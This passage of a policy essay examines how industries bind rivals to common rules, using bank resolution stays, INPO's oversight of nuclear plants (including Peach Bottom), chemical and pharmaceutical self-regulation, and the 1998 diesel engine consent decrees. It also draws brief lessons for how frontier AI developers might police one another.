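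Something like this happened when Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, failed in September 2008. Many of its trading partners cancelled their contracts at once. Those that owed it money tended to stop paying without cancelling, according to the Federal Reserve's *Restrictions on Qualified Financial Contracts of Systemically Important U.S. Banking Organizations* (2017). All of them might have lost less if everyone had waited, but none wanted to wait while the others got out.

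Several countries then passed laws that suspend cancellation for a short time when a large bank fails. A foreign court might not apply another country's law to a contract signed under its own, however. So the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the industry's trade body, worked with regulators on a protocol, a standard amendment that changes all the existing contracts between any two companies that sign it. It works like this:

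1. The authorities put a failing bank into resolution, a special procedure for rescuing it or winding it up.
2. For up to 48 hours, the companies that trade with the bank may not cancel their contracts because of the failure.
3. The authorities use the time to move the contracts to a solvent bank or to a temporary company set up for the purpose.
4. If they succeed, the other parties permanently lose the right to cancel because of that failure, since they now deal with a company that can pay.
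5. If they do not, the right to cancel returns when the stay ends.

The trigger is an official act, so no signer has to judge whether a rival has failed. A party can normally still cancel if it is not paid what it is owed.

The protocol also deals with failures elsewhere in a banking group. Most derivatives belong to a bank's subsidiaries, but the contracts often let the other party cancel if the parent company failed, even when the subsidiary was still paying its debts. Regulators now prefer to put only the parent into resolution and make its shareholders and lenders absorb the losses while the subsidiaries keep operating. That plan cannot work if the parent's failure lets the other parties cancel their contracts with the subsidiaries. The protocol therefore restricts cancellation against a healthy subsidiary even when the parent goes through an ordinary US bankruptcy, though this part had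 to wait for US rules. It does not restrict the right to cancel a contract with a company that is itself in ordinary bankruptcy, as ISDA (2014) noted at launch.

Eighteen banks, including JP Morgan Chase, Deutsche Bank, HSBC and Credit Suisse, agreed to sign in October 2014. Their signatures took effect on 1 January 2015. ISDA (2014) said stays would then cover more than 90 percent of the banks' outstanding derivatives, measured by face value.

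### Why the funds refused

The banks' customers, including pension funds, hedge funds and asset managers, would not join. They argued that their legal duty to their investors prevented them from giving up a valuable right for nothing. ISDA wrote in *Resolution Protocol: Staying Power?* that "they're right". Thomas Donegan, a lawyer at Shearman & Sterling, told the Financial Times that the protocol "appears to offer them nothing in return", according to *New Swaps Protocol* (2014). A bank that signs accepts a limit on its own rights but gains some protection if it fails, because the other 17 banks have to wait too. Pension funds don't get this benefit, because nobody was worried about a run on them.

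In *Banks Agree to ISDA Resolution Stay Protocol Despite Buy-Side Resistance*, Beaumont (2014) pointed out that even one fund that stayed out would have an advantage over the failing bank's other trading partners, since it could cancel its contracts and sell its collateral while they had to wait 48 hours. Staying out would become more valuable as more companies signed.

ISDA separated the funds from the banks and left the problem to regulators. The 18 banks agreed to go first, but their protocol had what ISDA called a sunset clause. If the rest of the market did not come under a particular country's stay within a specified time, the banks could give notice and stop honouring it.

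### The rule of 2017

The Federal Reserve did so on 1 September 2017. It had no general authority over hedge funds or foreign pension schemes, so it regulated the banks they had to trade with. Its rule covered the eight American banks whose failure would be most dangerous to the financial system, including JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Goldman Sachs, and the US operations of their foreign equivalents. Two other banking agencies were to issue matching rules for the subsidiaries they supervised. A covered bank may not be party to a contract that lets the other side cancel because the bank's parent or another affiliate has entered resolution. If the American stay might not bind the other side, the contract must also state expressly that the other side accepts it. The National Law Review's *Federal Reserve Restricts Termination of Qualified Financial Contracts* (2017) summarises the rule as barring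 the banks from entering into a contract unless the other side has agreed to the stay.

The Federal Reserve prevented customers from accepting the stay in new contracts while keeping their old ones unchanged. If a bank makes even one new trade with a customer after the compliance date, it must bring that customer's older contracts into line as well. A fund could keep its old rights only by never trading with that banking group again.

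The rule applied in stages from 1 January 2019, first to contracts between the largest banks, then to their contracts with most other financial firms, and last to those with community banks and everyone else, according to the Federal Reserve (2017). Companies could comply by signing the industry's protocol, which saved them from negotiating thousands of amendments one at a time. A later version also let funds accept the stay for one bank at a time. *Flexibility of new stay protocol seen as draw for buy side* reports that lawyers thought this eased the worry about funds' duty to investors. The rule itself must have helped too, because a manager gives up little by waiving a right that no large bank will offer any longer.

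Some who commented on the draft rule objected that it made a failed bank's customers bear the cost of the failure, and that only Congress should take away contractual rights. Beaumont had warned in 2014 that business might move to banks and countries outside the rules. Other financial centres have adopted similar requirements, which limits that danger. But the objection about customers is fair, because the stay exposes them to a small extra risk for the benefit of the whole financial system without compensating them.

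### No real test so far

None of the large banks bound by the protocol appears to have entered resolution since 2015, so the contractual stay has not been tested in a real failure. Credit Suisse, one of the original 18, came close to collapse in March 2023. The Swiss authorities arranged for UBS, another of the 18, to buy it instead of putting it into resolution, so the stay was never triggered. Silicon Valley Bank failed that month, but it was too small for the 2017 rule, and an older federal law already suspended the cancellation of its derivatives.

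Beaumont doubted, with some reason, that any bank would take over a portfolio like Lehman's after two days of checking. Lehman was reported to have had as many as 6,000 master agreements, the framework contracts that govern individual trades, and it was still arguing over what its trades were worth six years after it collapsed. Earlier in 2014, ISDA had published a model clause that people expected to allow a stay of up to 90 days. Beaumont took the much shorter stay as a sign of the banks' resistance.

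The plan to put only the parent company into resolution addresses part of this, because the subsidiaries keep their contracts and no buyer has to value them over a weekend. But it does not address her other point, that trading partners who expect a stay will leave before it starts. If a pause is set to begin at an announced event, everyone has a reason to act just before it.

### Taxing outsiders or shutting them out

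The escrow laws let cigarette companies stay out of the settlement if they paid money into escrow. The stay rule gives no such option to anyone who wants to trade with the largest banks. It is also much easier to police. States had to find small manufacturers, some of them abroad, and follow their cigarettes through distributors and shops, while bank supervisors can read the contracts of a few dozen institutions that they already examine. In the incentive condition, p is therefore close to 1 for the banks but was often far lower for the cigarette companies.

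But this works only if outsiders need the companies that control access to the market. A fund that trades derivatives on a large scale has few alternatives to the biggest banks, whereas a cigarette maker needs nothing from Philip Morris. When the tax on cigarette makers proved easy to avoid, the states had to control access themselves, by banning the sale of brands whose makers did not pay. For frontier AI developers, the nearest equivalent to the large banks may be the few suppliers of advanced chips and cloud computing.

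The choice between a charge and a ban also depends on what harm an outsider can do. If one more company advertises cigarettes to teenagers, the harm is roughly in proportion to its sales, and a charge on each pack at least keeps those sales down. But in a bank run, a few large customers withdrawing early can start a rush that leaves the others with nothing to gain by waiting. A fee for early withdrawal would work less well than a ban, since the customers with the most at stake would pay the fee and withdraw anyway.

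The signers also took different risks. The cigarette makers promised to pay forever and relied on 46 legislatures to protect them. Whenever they thought a state had not tried hard enough, they faced years of arbitration. The banks could withdraw from a country's stay if the rest of the market was not bound in time. This made their commitment formally weaker, but it let a bank sign before its competitors' customers did without risking a permanent disadvantage.

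## Industry bodies that police their own members

Cigarette makers and banks needed governments to deal with companies that stayed out of an agreement. An industry body also has to deal with members that ignore its rules, usually with nothing stronger than criticism and the threat of expulsion. American nuclear utilities have probably used those two measures more effectively than any other industry, but they had the backing of a federal regulator.

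In March 1979 a reactor core partly melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Little radiation escaped, but the accident threatened every company that owned a reactor, because the public did not distinguish good operators from bad ones. A presidential commission told the industry to police its own standards and accept stricter regulation. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company licensed to run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it since. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) draws on well over 100 interviews to explain how companies that had kept to themselves came to supervise one another.

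### How INPO inspects and grades a plant

INPO has 22 members and a budget of about $110 million a year, mostly from their dues, according to its own chapter in NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026). The members' chief executives sit on its board. The fullest public description of its grading comes from the commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011). The process works roughly like this:

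1. A team visits each plant about every two years. In 2011 a typical team had 20 people: a third from INPO's permanent staff, a third on long loan from the industry, and a third borrowed from other utilities for that visit. They spent two weeks at the plant and watched its operators at work and in a simulator.
2. INPO compares what the team saw with standards that go beyond the law, lists the weaknesses and grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5.
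3. Each November, INPO's president reveals every plant's grade to all the chief executives in a private room. One whose plant received a 4 has to explain it on the spot. At dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1.
4. The plant writes a plan to fix its problems, and INPO checks progress and can send experts from other companies to help.
5. If a company does not respond, INPO goes to its chief executive, then to its board, and can finally suspend its membership.

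In 2011 about 40 percent of nuclear plants had a 1, the best rating from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and 10 to 15 percent had a 3 or 4. Michael Morris, who ran the utility American Electric Power, told Claims Journal in 2010, "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately."

The public never sees the grades. INPO argues that plant staff would stop speaking frankly if outsiders could use its reports against them. This is plausible, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether INPO is too lenient. The one exception to confidentiality is that if INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules and the company has not reported it, INPO makes sure the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finds out.

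### Why utilities pay for each other's accidents

Embarrassment is a weak penalty, but two kinds of insurance give the utilities a financial stake in INPO's work. The first comes from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs compensation for people harmed by a nuclear accident. Each large plant must carry $500 million of liability insurance. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all the large reactors in the country must contribute, whoever was at fault. The maximum is now roughly $160 million per reactor, payable in yearly instalments. A company with 20 reactors could therefore owe about $3.2 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

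Few other laws give competitors such a good reason to inspect each other. But the Act also caps what a careless operator can owe, which weakens that operator's own reason to be careful. Every owner also contributes the same amount per reactor, whatever its grade. No accident has yet been expensive enough for the owners to have to pay into this second layer.

The other kind of insurance covers damage to the plant itself. Most of it comes from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the utilities own. NEIL sees INPO's evaluations and charges less for plants that INPO grades well. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had equivalent oversight, and none has tried. Since the NRC requires plants to carry about $1 billion of property insurance, expulsion from INPO could put a company's licence at risk. L is therefore very large in the incentive condition.

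### Asleep at Peach Bottom

The Philadelphia Electric Company ran two reactors at Peach Bottom, in southern Pennsylvania. INPO's president, Zack Pate, later described their history in a letter to the company's board, and the company's president forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin 1988). In December 1984 INPO's evaluators found clear evidence that performance was declining. A year later they put the plant in the lowest of five categories, and Pate told the chief executive that its standards were "unacceptably low". Managers became defensive, and INPO made a follow-up visit. Pate also met the chief executive privately. INPO re-inspected the plant early, in October 1986, and raised its grade from 5 to 4.

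The NRC had no more success. One of its inspectors saw an operator apparently asleep in June 1985. A year later the agency fined the company $200,000 for a series of operator errors. Three earlier penalties had also involved mistakes by staff. In November 1986 the NRC's chairman met the chief executive to express his concern.

The plant finally closed because of a tip. In late 1986 the company hired six General Electric engineers to sit with the operators on each shift and help them become more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers reported what they saw to managers, and when nothing changed, they told the NRC. The agency received the information on 24 March 1987 and ordered the plant to stay shut from 31 March, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988). Witnesses later described operators playing video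 games and having rubber band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

The oil spill commission gave INPO too much credit for the Peach Bottom shutdown. *Changing Business as Usual* attributes the shutdown order to INPO's concerns, but Pate credited the engineers in his own letter. The commission also wrote that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, yet Peach Bottom received one in early 1986 and kept running. No one stopped the reactors until 27 months after INPO's first warning.

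INPO had much more influence after the shutdown, because the company now needed the NRC's approval to restart. The company's first recovery plan, in August 1987, mostly blamed the plant. INPO and a panel of industry advisers replied that the underlying problem was at headquarters, and in October the NRC set the plan aside until the company revised it. INPO's September inspection had put the plant back in the lowest category. When its team presented further problems in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him this when he had just reorganised.

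Pate wrote to the board on 11 January 1988. He called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and argued that moving the same managers into new jobs would not change the company. He noted that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs but nobody at headquarters appeared to have been held responsible. He also asked the company to send copies to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Those copies may have had more effect than the criticism, because the recipients controlled the company's insurance, part of its investment and its permission to operate.

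Austin resigned on 3 February, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group, and the NRC recorded that the chief executive retired in March. In April their successor told the NRC that the shutdown order had been necessary. The agency fined the company $1.25 million that August, the largest penalty it had ever imposed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*. It also fined most of the operators but let them keep their licences, partly because they had been candid and had completed retraining.

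On 17 April 1989 the NRC voted 3–0 to let the plant restart. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reports that 24 of the 39 control room operators had worked there before the shutdown, and that the company had replaced their high-backed chairs with less comfortable ones. One reactor restarted first, and the NRC inspected the other that November to check whether it was ready. The title of GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1989) indicates that congressional auditors thought the agency's restart decisions were reasonable but wanted it to set criteria for them.

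The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, 200 times the record fine. Most of the penalty F therefore came from stopping the plant, which only the NRC could order. INPO's letter seems to have helped remove the executives, but INPO had criticised them for three years, and they kept their jobs until the reactors had been idle for ten months.

### Better performance, but how much of it is INPO's?

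American reactors run far more reliably than they did before INPO. They operated about 60 percent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and have operated more than 90 percent of the time since the late 2000s. This reliability saves money as well as reducing risk, because INPO estimates that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

Nobody can say precisely how much of this is due to INPO. Every operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare with. The NRC also tightened its rules over the same years, and experienced operators bought plants from weaker ones. Competition in electricity markets made an idle reactor more expensive to own. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that MIT researchers modelled INPO's effects in 1998 and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. But a model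 has to assume how plants would have performed without INPO, which is what is in doubt.

Accidents are too rare to show whether safety has improved. About 100 reactors have run for 45 years since Three Mile Island, or about 4,500 reactor-years, without a core melting. If the true risk in 1979 was one such accident in every 5,000 reactor-years, we would expect 0.9 accidents over that period, and the chance of having none would be about 41 percent even if safety had never improved. If the risk in 1979 was one in 500, the same record would be overwhelming evidence of improvement, but we cannot tell from a single accident which figure is right.

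There have also been near misses. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which INPO had evaluated for about two decades, found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. INPO's recent statements about its progress also differ somewhat. In a text dated January 2025 it called its goal of halving the number of consequential events by 2030 "challenging". A year later one of its executives, Jeff Place, said the industry had beaten its annual targets every year (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*). Both statements may be true, but outsiders lack the data to check them.

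Rees's interviews are better evidence of how INPO changed managers' behavior than of how much it reduced the risk of an accident. INPO probably helped, given the long record of inspections and rising reliability, but Peach Bottom suggests it would have helped less without the NRC.

### Responsible Care, the chemical industry's pledge

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The chemical industry's reputation suffered badly, and most of the public did not distinguish one company from another. Canadian companies responded with a programme called Responsible Care. The main American trade association adopted it in 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

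Members promised to follow more than 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, emergency plans and worker safety. The practices specified what companies had to organise but not how far they had to cut their emissions. Each member assessed its own progress once a year, and the association had no outside inspectors. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company but had never done so for breaking the code.

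King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether this worked. They used government data from 1987 to 1996 on toxic emissions from 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and predicted each plant's emissions from its size and type of production. A plant that emitted more than predicted counted as dirty for its kind. They then compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

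Members were larger, better known and dirtier than other companies. In the basic comparison, they improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but few companies joined or left during the study, so that test had little power to detect a difference. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half and improved faster after 1990, but the members' own rate of improvement did not increase.

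Members might have looked worse because they reported their pollution more honestly than others. But Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) reached an even less favourable result with a different method. The study followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and used pressures on the parent company to correct for companies choosing whether to join. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4 percent a year.

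The same two economists found that the programme worked much better against accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, also published in 2013, estimates that membership reduced the likelihood of an accident by about 69 percent. One possible reason is that an explosion destroys a company's own equipment and makes the news, whereas releasing somewhat more waste than it should saves a company money and few people notice. If so, a code without penalties can still help companies do what is already in their interest.

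King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs sanctions from informed outsiders, and cited Rees's description of the NRC's role behind INPO as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The American association had strengthened its programme by 2002, replacing the old codes and requiring outside verification of members' security measures, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Both pollution studies cover the period before those changes, so they can't show whether outside checks fixed the problem.

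### Novo Nordisk loses its membership

Even an industry body willing to punish a member may not be able to hurt it much. In March 2023 the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI) suspended Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drugs Saxenda and Wegovy, for two years. Novo Nordisk had paid for weight management courses for health professionals, and the panel that enforces the industry's code found that the courses were disguised promotion of Saxenda. The suspension was only the eighth in about 40 years.

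The suspension damaged the company's reputation but did not stop it from selling anything. Novo Nordisk launched Wegovy in Britain that September, while still suspended, and in the same week became Europe's most valuable listed company. Its worldwide sales rose by 31 percent that year. British sales are a small part of that total and might have grown faster without the scandal, but there is no sign that the suspension cost the company nearly as much as it earned from the new drugs.

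A trade association offers members influence, contacts and a share in its lobbying. Nash points out that companies can enjoy many of those benefits without joining, since a law that helps the industry also helps non-members. The loss L from expulsion is therefore small for a company whose product is in high demand. The ABPI's code has official power behind it, because Britain's medicines regulator can act against unlawful advertising whether or not a company belongs to the association. But the suspension itself did not take away any licences or customers.

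### An INPO for oil rigs

The commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon oil spill wanted offshore drilling companies to create their own version of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The explosion had killed 11 people, and the government had stopped deepwater drilling for several months, so BP's failures had halted work even at careful companies. The commission proposed expert audits, with the results going to each company's board and insurers. It insisted that the new body be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbied against stricter safety rules.

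The industry had some reasonable objections. Rex Tillerson, the chief executive of ExxonMobil, pointed out that drilling companies, unlike nuclear plants, work in changing locations with new technology. The head of the federal drilling regulator warned that companies might not want inspectors to see confidential methods that rivals could copy.

In 2011 the industry founded the Center for Offshore Safety, but put it inside the American Petroleum Institute. The center accredits auditors and publishes combined safety data without naming companies. This helped, particularly once federal rules required drilling companies to have independent audits, but the center left out the parts of INPO that put the most pressure on managers. The companies do not hear each other's grades in a closed room, and they do not share liability as reactor owners do.

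### Reactor startups keep their distance

INPO may no longer be able to count on every company joining. In April 2026 Camacho asked nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors about their plans. Only Natura Resources was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join within the year, three others left the possibility open without committing, and four gave no answer. This is more hesitation than refusal, and few of these companies have ever run a reactor. Aalo Atomics said it was "too early" to commit before it knew how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors.

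Place gives newcomers the old argument that an accident at any plant will hurt them all. This may be less convincing to a startup that could run out of money long before it has an accident. The financial ties are also weaker, because the shared layer of Price-Anderson liability applies only to reactors of at least 100 megawatts and would exclude the smallest designs. Insurers may still ask for an INPO evaluation, and companies that seek a licence by the usual routes must meet a federal training rule that existing operators satisfy through INPO's accreditation.

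The NRC plans to do fewer inspections. Its chair, Ho Nieh, has justified this by citing the industry's strong safety culture, and he described INPO's process as far more intrusive than the NRC's. He may well be right about the inspections, but the executives at Peach Bottom ignored INPO's thorough criticism until the NRC shut down their reactors, so a weaker NRC could also weaken INPO.

### Could AI companies police one another?

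*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) drew eight lessons from aviation and nuclear power for two AI consortia, the Frontier Model Forum, which several leading developers had founded, and another that worked with the US government's AI Safety Institute. The paper argued that voluntary initiatives can bring the companies' own expertise to bear on new risks. That is a good argument for having an industry body inspect its members. In nuclear power, INPO pays competitive salaries and borrows people who run reactors, and an AI body could recruit engineers who understand large training runs in the same way. The argument is weaker for having the body discipline its members, because aviation and nuclear power both have regulators that can ground an aircraft or close a plant.

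AI developers would also find it harder than utilities did to let in each other's engineers. In 1979 most American utilities had a monopoly in their own territory, so they could lend an engineer to another company's struggling plant without losing customers. An OpenAI engineer visiting Anthropic could learn things worth billions of dollars. An AI industry body would therefore need permanent inspectors who do not work for a rival, and it would have to keep technical secrets out of its reports without hiding safety problems.

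Expulsion would also have to deprive a company of something it could not easily replace. A frontier developer with a popular model is in much the same position as Novo Nordisk was, and could probably manage without attending the body's meetings. The body would have more power if insurers or government customers refused to deal with any company it expelled, as NEIL might with a utility that left INPO.

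The nuclear industry's liability rules may be a better model than INPO's meetings. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposed that frontier developers be liable for catastrophes up to a limit, whether or not they were at fault, and be required to insure against them. Insurers would then have a reason to monitor the companies and press for stricter rules. If developers also shared liability, as reactor operators do under the Price-Anderson Act, rivals would have the same reason. If every large developer owed up to $5 billion for a catastrophe caused by any of them, each would want to know what the others were training. The payment would not deter a company that expected to gain far more from a secret training run, but its rivals would have a strong incentive to find the run and report it. Congress would have to impose such a scheme, because companies are unlikely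 to volunteer to pay for damage caused by a competitor.

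## Court decrees that bound several rivals at once

A court can fine a company or punish it for contempt, whereas an industry body can expel a member. But an order against one company doesn't bind its competitors, which gives that company a strong reason to fight it. A government can avoid this by bringing cases against all the main competitors and settling them on the same day, on nearly the same terms. Each company then knows what its rivals have promised and that a judge can punish them for breaking those promises, so it has less to fear from keeping its own. The US government settled this way with diesel engine makers in 1998 and with Wall Street banks in 2003.

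### Seven engine makers settle together

In 1997 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested a heavy diesel engine and found that it polluted much more on the highway than in the official 20-minute laboratory test. The engine's software timed fuel injection differently on the highway than under test conditions. The highway timing saved fuel, but it made the engine release up to three times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and damage the lungs.

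The government concluded that seven manufacturers, with 95 percent of the American market, had sold about 1.3 million engines with such software. All seven settled on 22 October 1998. They agreed to pay $83.4 million in civil penalties and $109.5 million for projects to reduce pollution, according to the Department of Justice's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998). The EPA expected them to spend at least another $850 million on cleaner new engines, repairs to old ones and testing.

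The companies' lawyers had negotiated with the government as a group, and the decrees were similar so that no company could gain an advantage by winning better terms, according to *United States of America v. Volvo Powertrain Corporation* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2012). Navistar, whose engines had caused the least excess pollution, was a partial exception. It could make up for about 40,000 tons of nitrogen oxides by other means, according to a Federal Register notice (1998).

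The manufacturers denied breaking the law and argued that the rules had not clearly prohibited their software. According to Transport Topics' *'EPA Betrayed Us'*, some said the EPA had known about the software. But the manufacturers needed an annual EPA certificate for each type of engine they sold, and a refusal would have shut down their assembly lines at once.

The manufacturers also said they could not remove the software immediately without making their engines unmarketable. The EPA gave them four years to redesign the engines, letting them sell engines with modified versions of the software, under temporary limits, until 1 October 2002. In return, their engines had to meet a new standard from that date, 15 months before it applied to everyone in January 2004. The new standard allowed 2.5 grams of nitrogen oxides and unburned hydrocarbons combined per unit of work, while the old limit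 was 4 grams of nitrogen oxides alone.

The civil penalty came to about $63 per engine. NACAA, which represents state and local air pollution agencies, told the government it was dismayed by such a lenient approach. The criticism is fair if the penalty was meant to punish the companies, but the early deadline cost them far more than the penalty did.

### Tests that software could not anticipate

A company that knows exactly what an emissions test or an AI safety test involves can design its product to pass that test and little else. The decrees therefore kept the laboratory test but added others. Engines had to pass a European test at steady speeds, like those at which the software had switched the engines' timing. They also had to stay below a "not-to-exceed" limit in all normal driving. In Caterpillar's decree (EPA 2013), that limit was at first 1.75 times the laboratory standard for nitrogen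 oxides, then 1.25 times the new standard from October 2002.

Caterpillar also had to disclose and justify to the agency any software that made the emission controls less effective. It had to test engines already in use, give the government access to data from the engines' computers, and appoint a compliance auditor, whom the government could reject.

One limit, for emissions during hard acceleration, remained provisional until the EPA and the companies had reviewed more test results. Caterpillar's decree said that the final limit should be the same for every company, and that all of them had to consent to any change made by agreement. If one company took the question to court, Caterpillar would be bound by the result even if it had not joined the case. Without these terms, a company could have obtained an exemption for itself and left its rivals with the stricter rule.

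### Cummins defends the deadline

By early 2001 several of the manufacturers wanted more time. They had all planned to recirculate cooled exhaust gas through the engine, but the EPA worried about the software that would protect the new equipment from condensation and overheating. In March, Caterpillar abandoned that design for its own, which it knew would not be ready in time. In April, Cummins announced that it would meet the deadline, and Mack soon said the same. The government refused in June to amend the decrees. Cummins's announcement probably made it easier to refuse, since manufacturers could no longer argue that nobody was able to comply.

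Caterpillar and Detroit Diesel asked the court for a delay in 2002. Cummins filed a brief opposing them, arguing that it had spent heavily to comply and that a delay would put it at a severe disadvantage. If Cummins had been the only company under a decree, it would have had good reason to support a delay.

In *United States of America v. Caterpillar, Inc* (2002), Judge Henry Kennedy refused to postpone the deadline. A court may modify a consent decree if circumstances change in a way the parties did not anticipate and compliance becomes substantially more onerous, unworkable or harmful to the public. The two companies relied mainly on cost, pointing out that the EPA had raised its estimate for the new standard from $300–$800 per engine to $8,943.

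Kennedy accepted the agency's explanation that these figures measured different things. The lower estimate was for improving an engine that already met the 4-gram limit. The higher one started from the engines the companies were actually selling, which emitted about 6 grams, so it included the cost of removing the disputed software. The EPA said the cost had risen by 22 percent on a like-for-like basis. The decree also stated that technical and financial difficulties would not excuse a company from complying, which made it hard to argue that nobody had foreseen them.

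The companies offered to cut the same amount of pollution by refitting older engines. Kennedy replied that an attractive alternative was not grounds for changing a decree, and that a delay would deny complying manufacturers the level playing field they had been promised.

### Early buyers, fees and an outsider

The decrees bound the manufacturers but not the trucking companies that bought from them. Those companies expected the new engines to add $1,500 to $6,000 to the price of a truck and to use 2 to 10 percent more fuel, and they had received prototypes too late to test them properly. So some bought extra trucks with old engines before the decrees' deadline. GAO's *Air Pollution* (2004) estimated that the decrees accounted for 19,000 to 24,000 of the roughly 93,000 heavy trucks built from April to September 2002. Orders then collapsed and stayed low until some time in 2003, and manufacturers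 laid off workers they had just hired.

The decrees prohibited stockpiling and other ways of evading the deadline, and the EPA investigated whether some manufacturers were encouraging customers to buy early, according to ENR's *EPA Is Probing Whether Manufacturers Undercut Clean Engine Sales*. But customers broke no promise by buying legal trucks in September. Banks' customers can similarly act before the 48-hour stay begins.

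A manufacturer that missed the deadline could still sell engines if it paid a fee on each one, used emissions credits, or matched late sales of old engines with early sales of clean ones. The EPA set the fee to match the cost of complying, so that late companies would gain no advantage over punctual ones. For the heaviest engines emitting 3 to 3.5 grams, the final rule set the fee between $3,640 and $6,946, about a quarter less than the agency had proposed. Caterpillar, which expected to pay, told investors that the effect that year would be "relatively immaterial".

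Caterpillar sold engines that missed the standard, and paid the fees, until November 2003. GAO's figures for the heaviest class of truck show who gained customers over those years:

| Engine maker | Position after October 2002 | Share in 1998 | Share in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caterpillar | Paid fees until November 2003 | 24% | 35% |
| Cummins | Met the standard | 31% | 21% |
| Detroit Diesel | Met the standard | 27% | 15% |
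| Mercedes | Not bound until 2004 | 0% | 10% |

The four manufacturers that met the standard, which also included Mack and Volvo, saw their combined share of this market fall from 73 percent in 1998 to 50 percent by September 2003. The decrees don't explain all of the fall, since some of it came before the deadline. Some business may also have moved within one group, because DaimlerChrysler, which made the Mercedes engines, had bought Detroit Diesel in 2000. Still, the fee evidently did not make customers indifferent between old and new engines. It was based on what a new engine was expected to cost, and many buyers also feared that the new engines would break down.

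Caterpillar's late change of design therefore did less damage than it might have. Transport Topics' *Caterpillar to Pay $2.55 Million for Sales of Engines* notes that the company stopped making heavy truck engines in the United States in 2009, but that was five years after the standard had become general law, so the decree was probably not the reason.

The air got cleaner more slowly than the EPA had hoped. The agency expected the early deadline to put 233,000 more trucks with cleaner engines on the road by January 2004. Two months before that date, manufacturers had built about 148,000 that fully or partly complied. The results were worse for another provision, which required manufacturers to supply kits that reset the software of older engines when their owners had them rebuilt. The EPA expected this to reach about 856,000 trucks. By September 2003 it had reached almost 60,000, and voluntary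 programmes had added 43,000. Owners were running their engines for longer before rebuilding them, and no decree required them to rebuild sooner.

### Volvo's sister company

The decrees also required certain engines for construction machinery and other off-road uses to meet the 2006 standard a year early. In late 2004 Volvo Penta, a Swedish company that belonged to the Volvo group but had not signed the decree, applied for American certificates for 8,354 such engines, which met the 2005 standard but not the 2006 one. A California official asked whether Penta knew about the decree, and one of its engineers replied that Penta was an independent company and not part of the decree. The EPA issued the certificates.

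In September 2005 Caterpillar tipped off the government. Penta had built the engines at a factory in Skövde owned by another Volvo company, Volvo Powertrain, which was bound by the decree. The government demanded about $72 million in 2008, and a judge awarded it in 2012. A federal appeals court upheld the award in *United States of America v. Volvo Powertrain Corporation* (Srinivasan, 2014). The final judgment was $71.6 million after a correction to the interest, and California received a fifth of it.

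Volvo lost because one sentence in the decree covered all engines "manufactured at any facility owned or operated by" the company that signed, no matter who applied for the certificate. Without that sentence, as Srinivasan pointed out, Volvo could have escaped the early standard by naming a different subsidiary as the manufacturer.

The penalty clause was drafted much worse. Read literally, it imposed a fine for breaking the off-road rule only on engines designed for the road, so nobody could ever have owed one. Because the decree was a court order, the trial judge could devise a remedy himself, whereas with an ordinary contract he would have had to look for evidence of what the parties had meant. He used the decree's own formula, reasoning that a smaller penalty might give Volvo an advantage over rivals that had complied or paid in full. Under the decree, the court had to consider how any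 ruling would affect the other manufacturers.

Before interest, the award came to about $7,900 per engine, roughly 125 times the 1998 civil penalty per engine. The penalty, F in the incentive condition, was therefore small for the original offence but large for breaking the decree that settled it.

Volvo Powertrain's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2014), which asked the Supreme Court to take the case, objected that 7,262 of the engines had been sold outside the United States, where the EPA has no authority. If so, the award was about $60,000 for each engine that could have polluted American air, which seems excessive. Srinivasan answered that Volvo had accepted American jurisdiction by asking for American certificates. There was also a practical difficulty, since Volvo estimated that it could trace fewer than a tenth of the engines.

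Business groups warned that companies will stop settling if courts read decrees this broadly, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates*. Companies need to know what they are agreeing to, but the decree allowed Volvo to ask the court to clarify its terms at any time, and California's question was an obvious occasion to do so.
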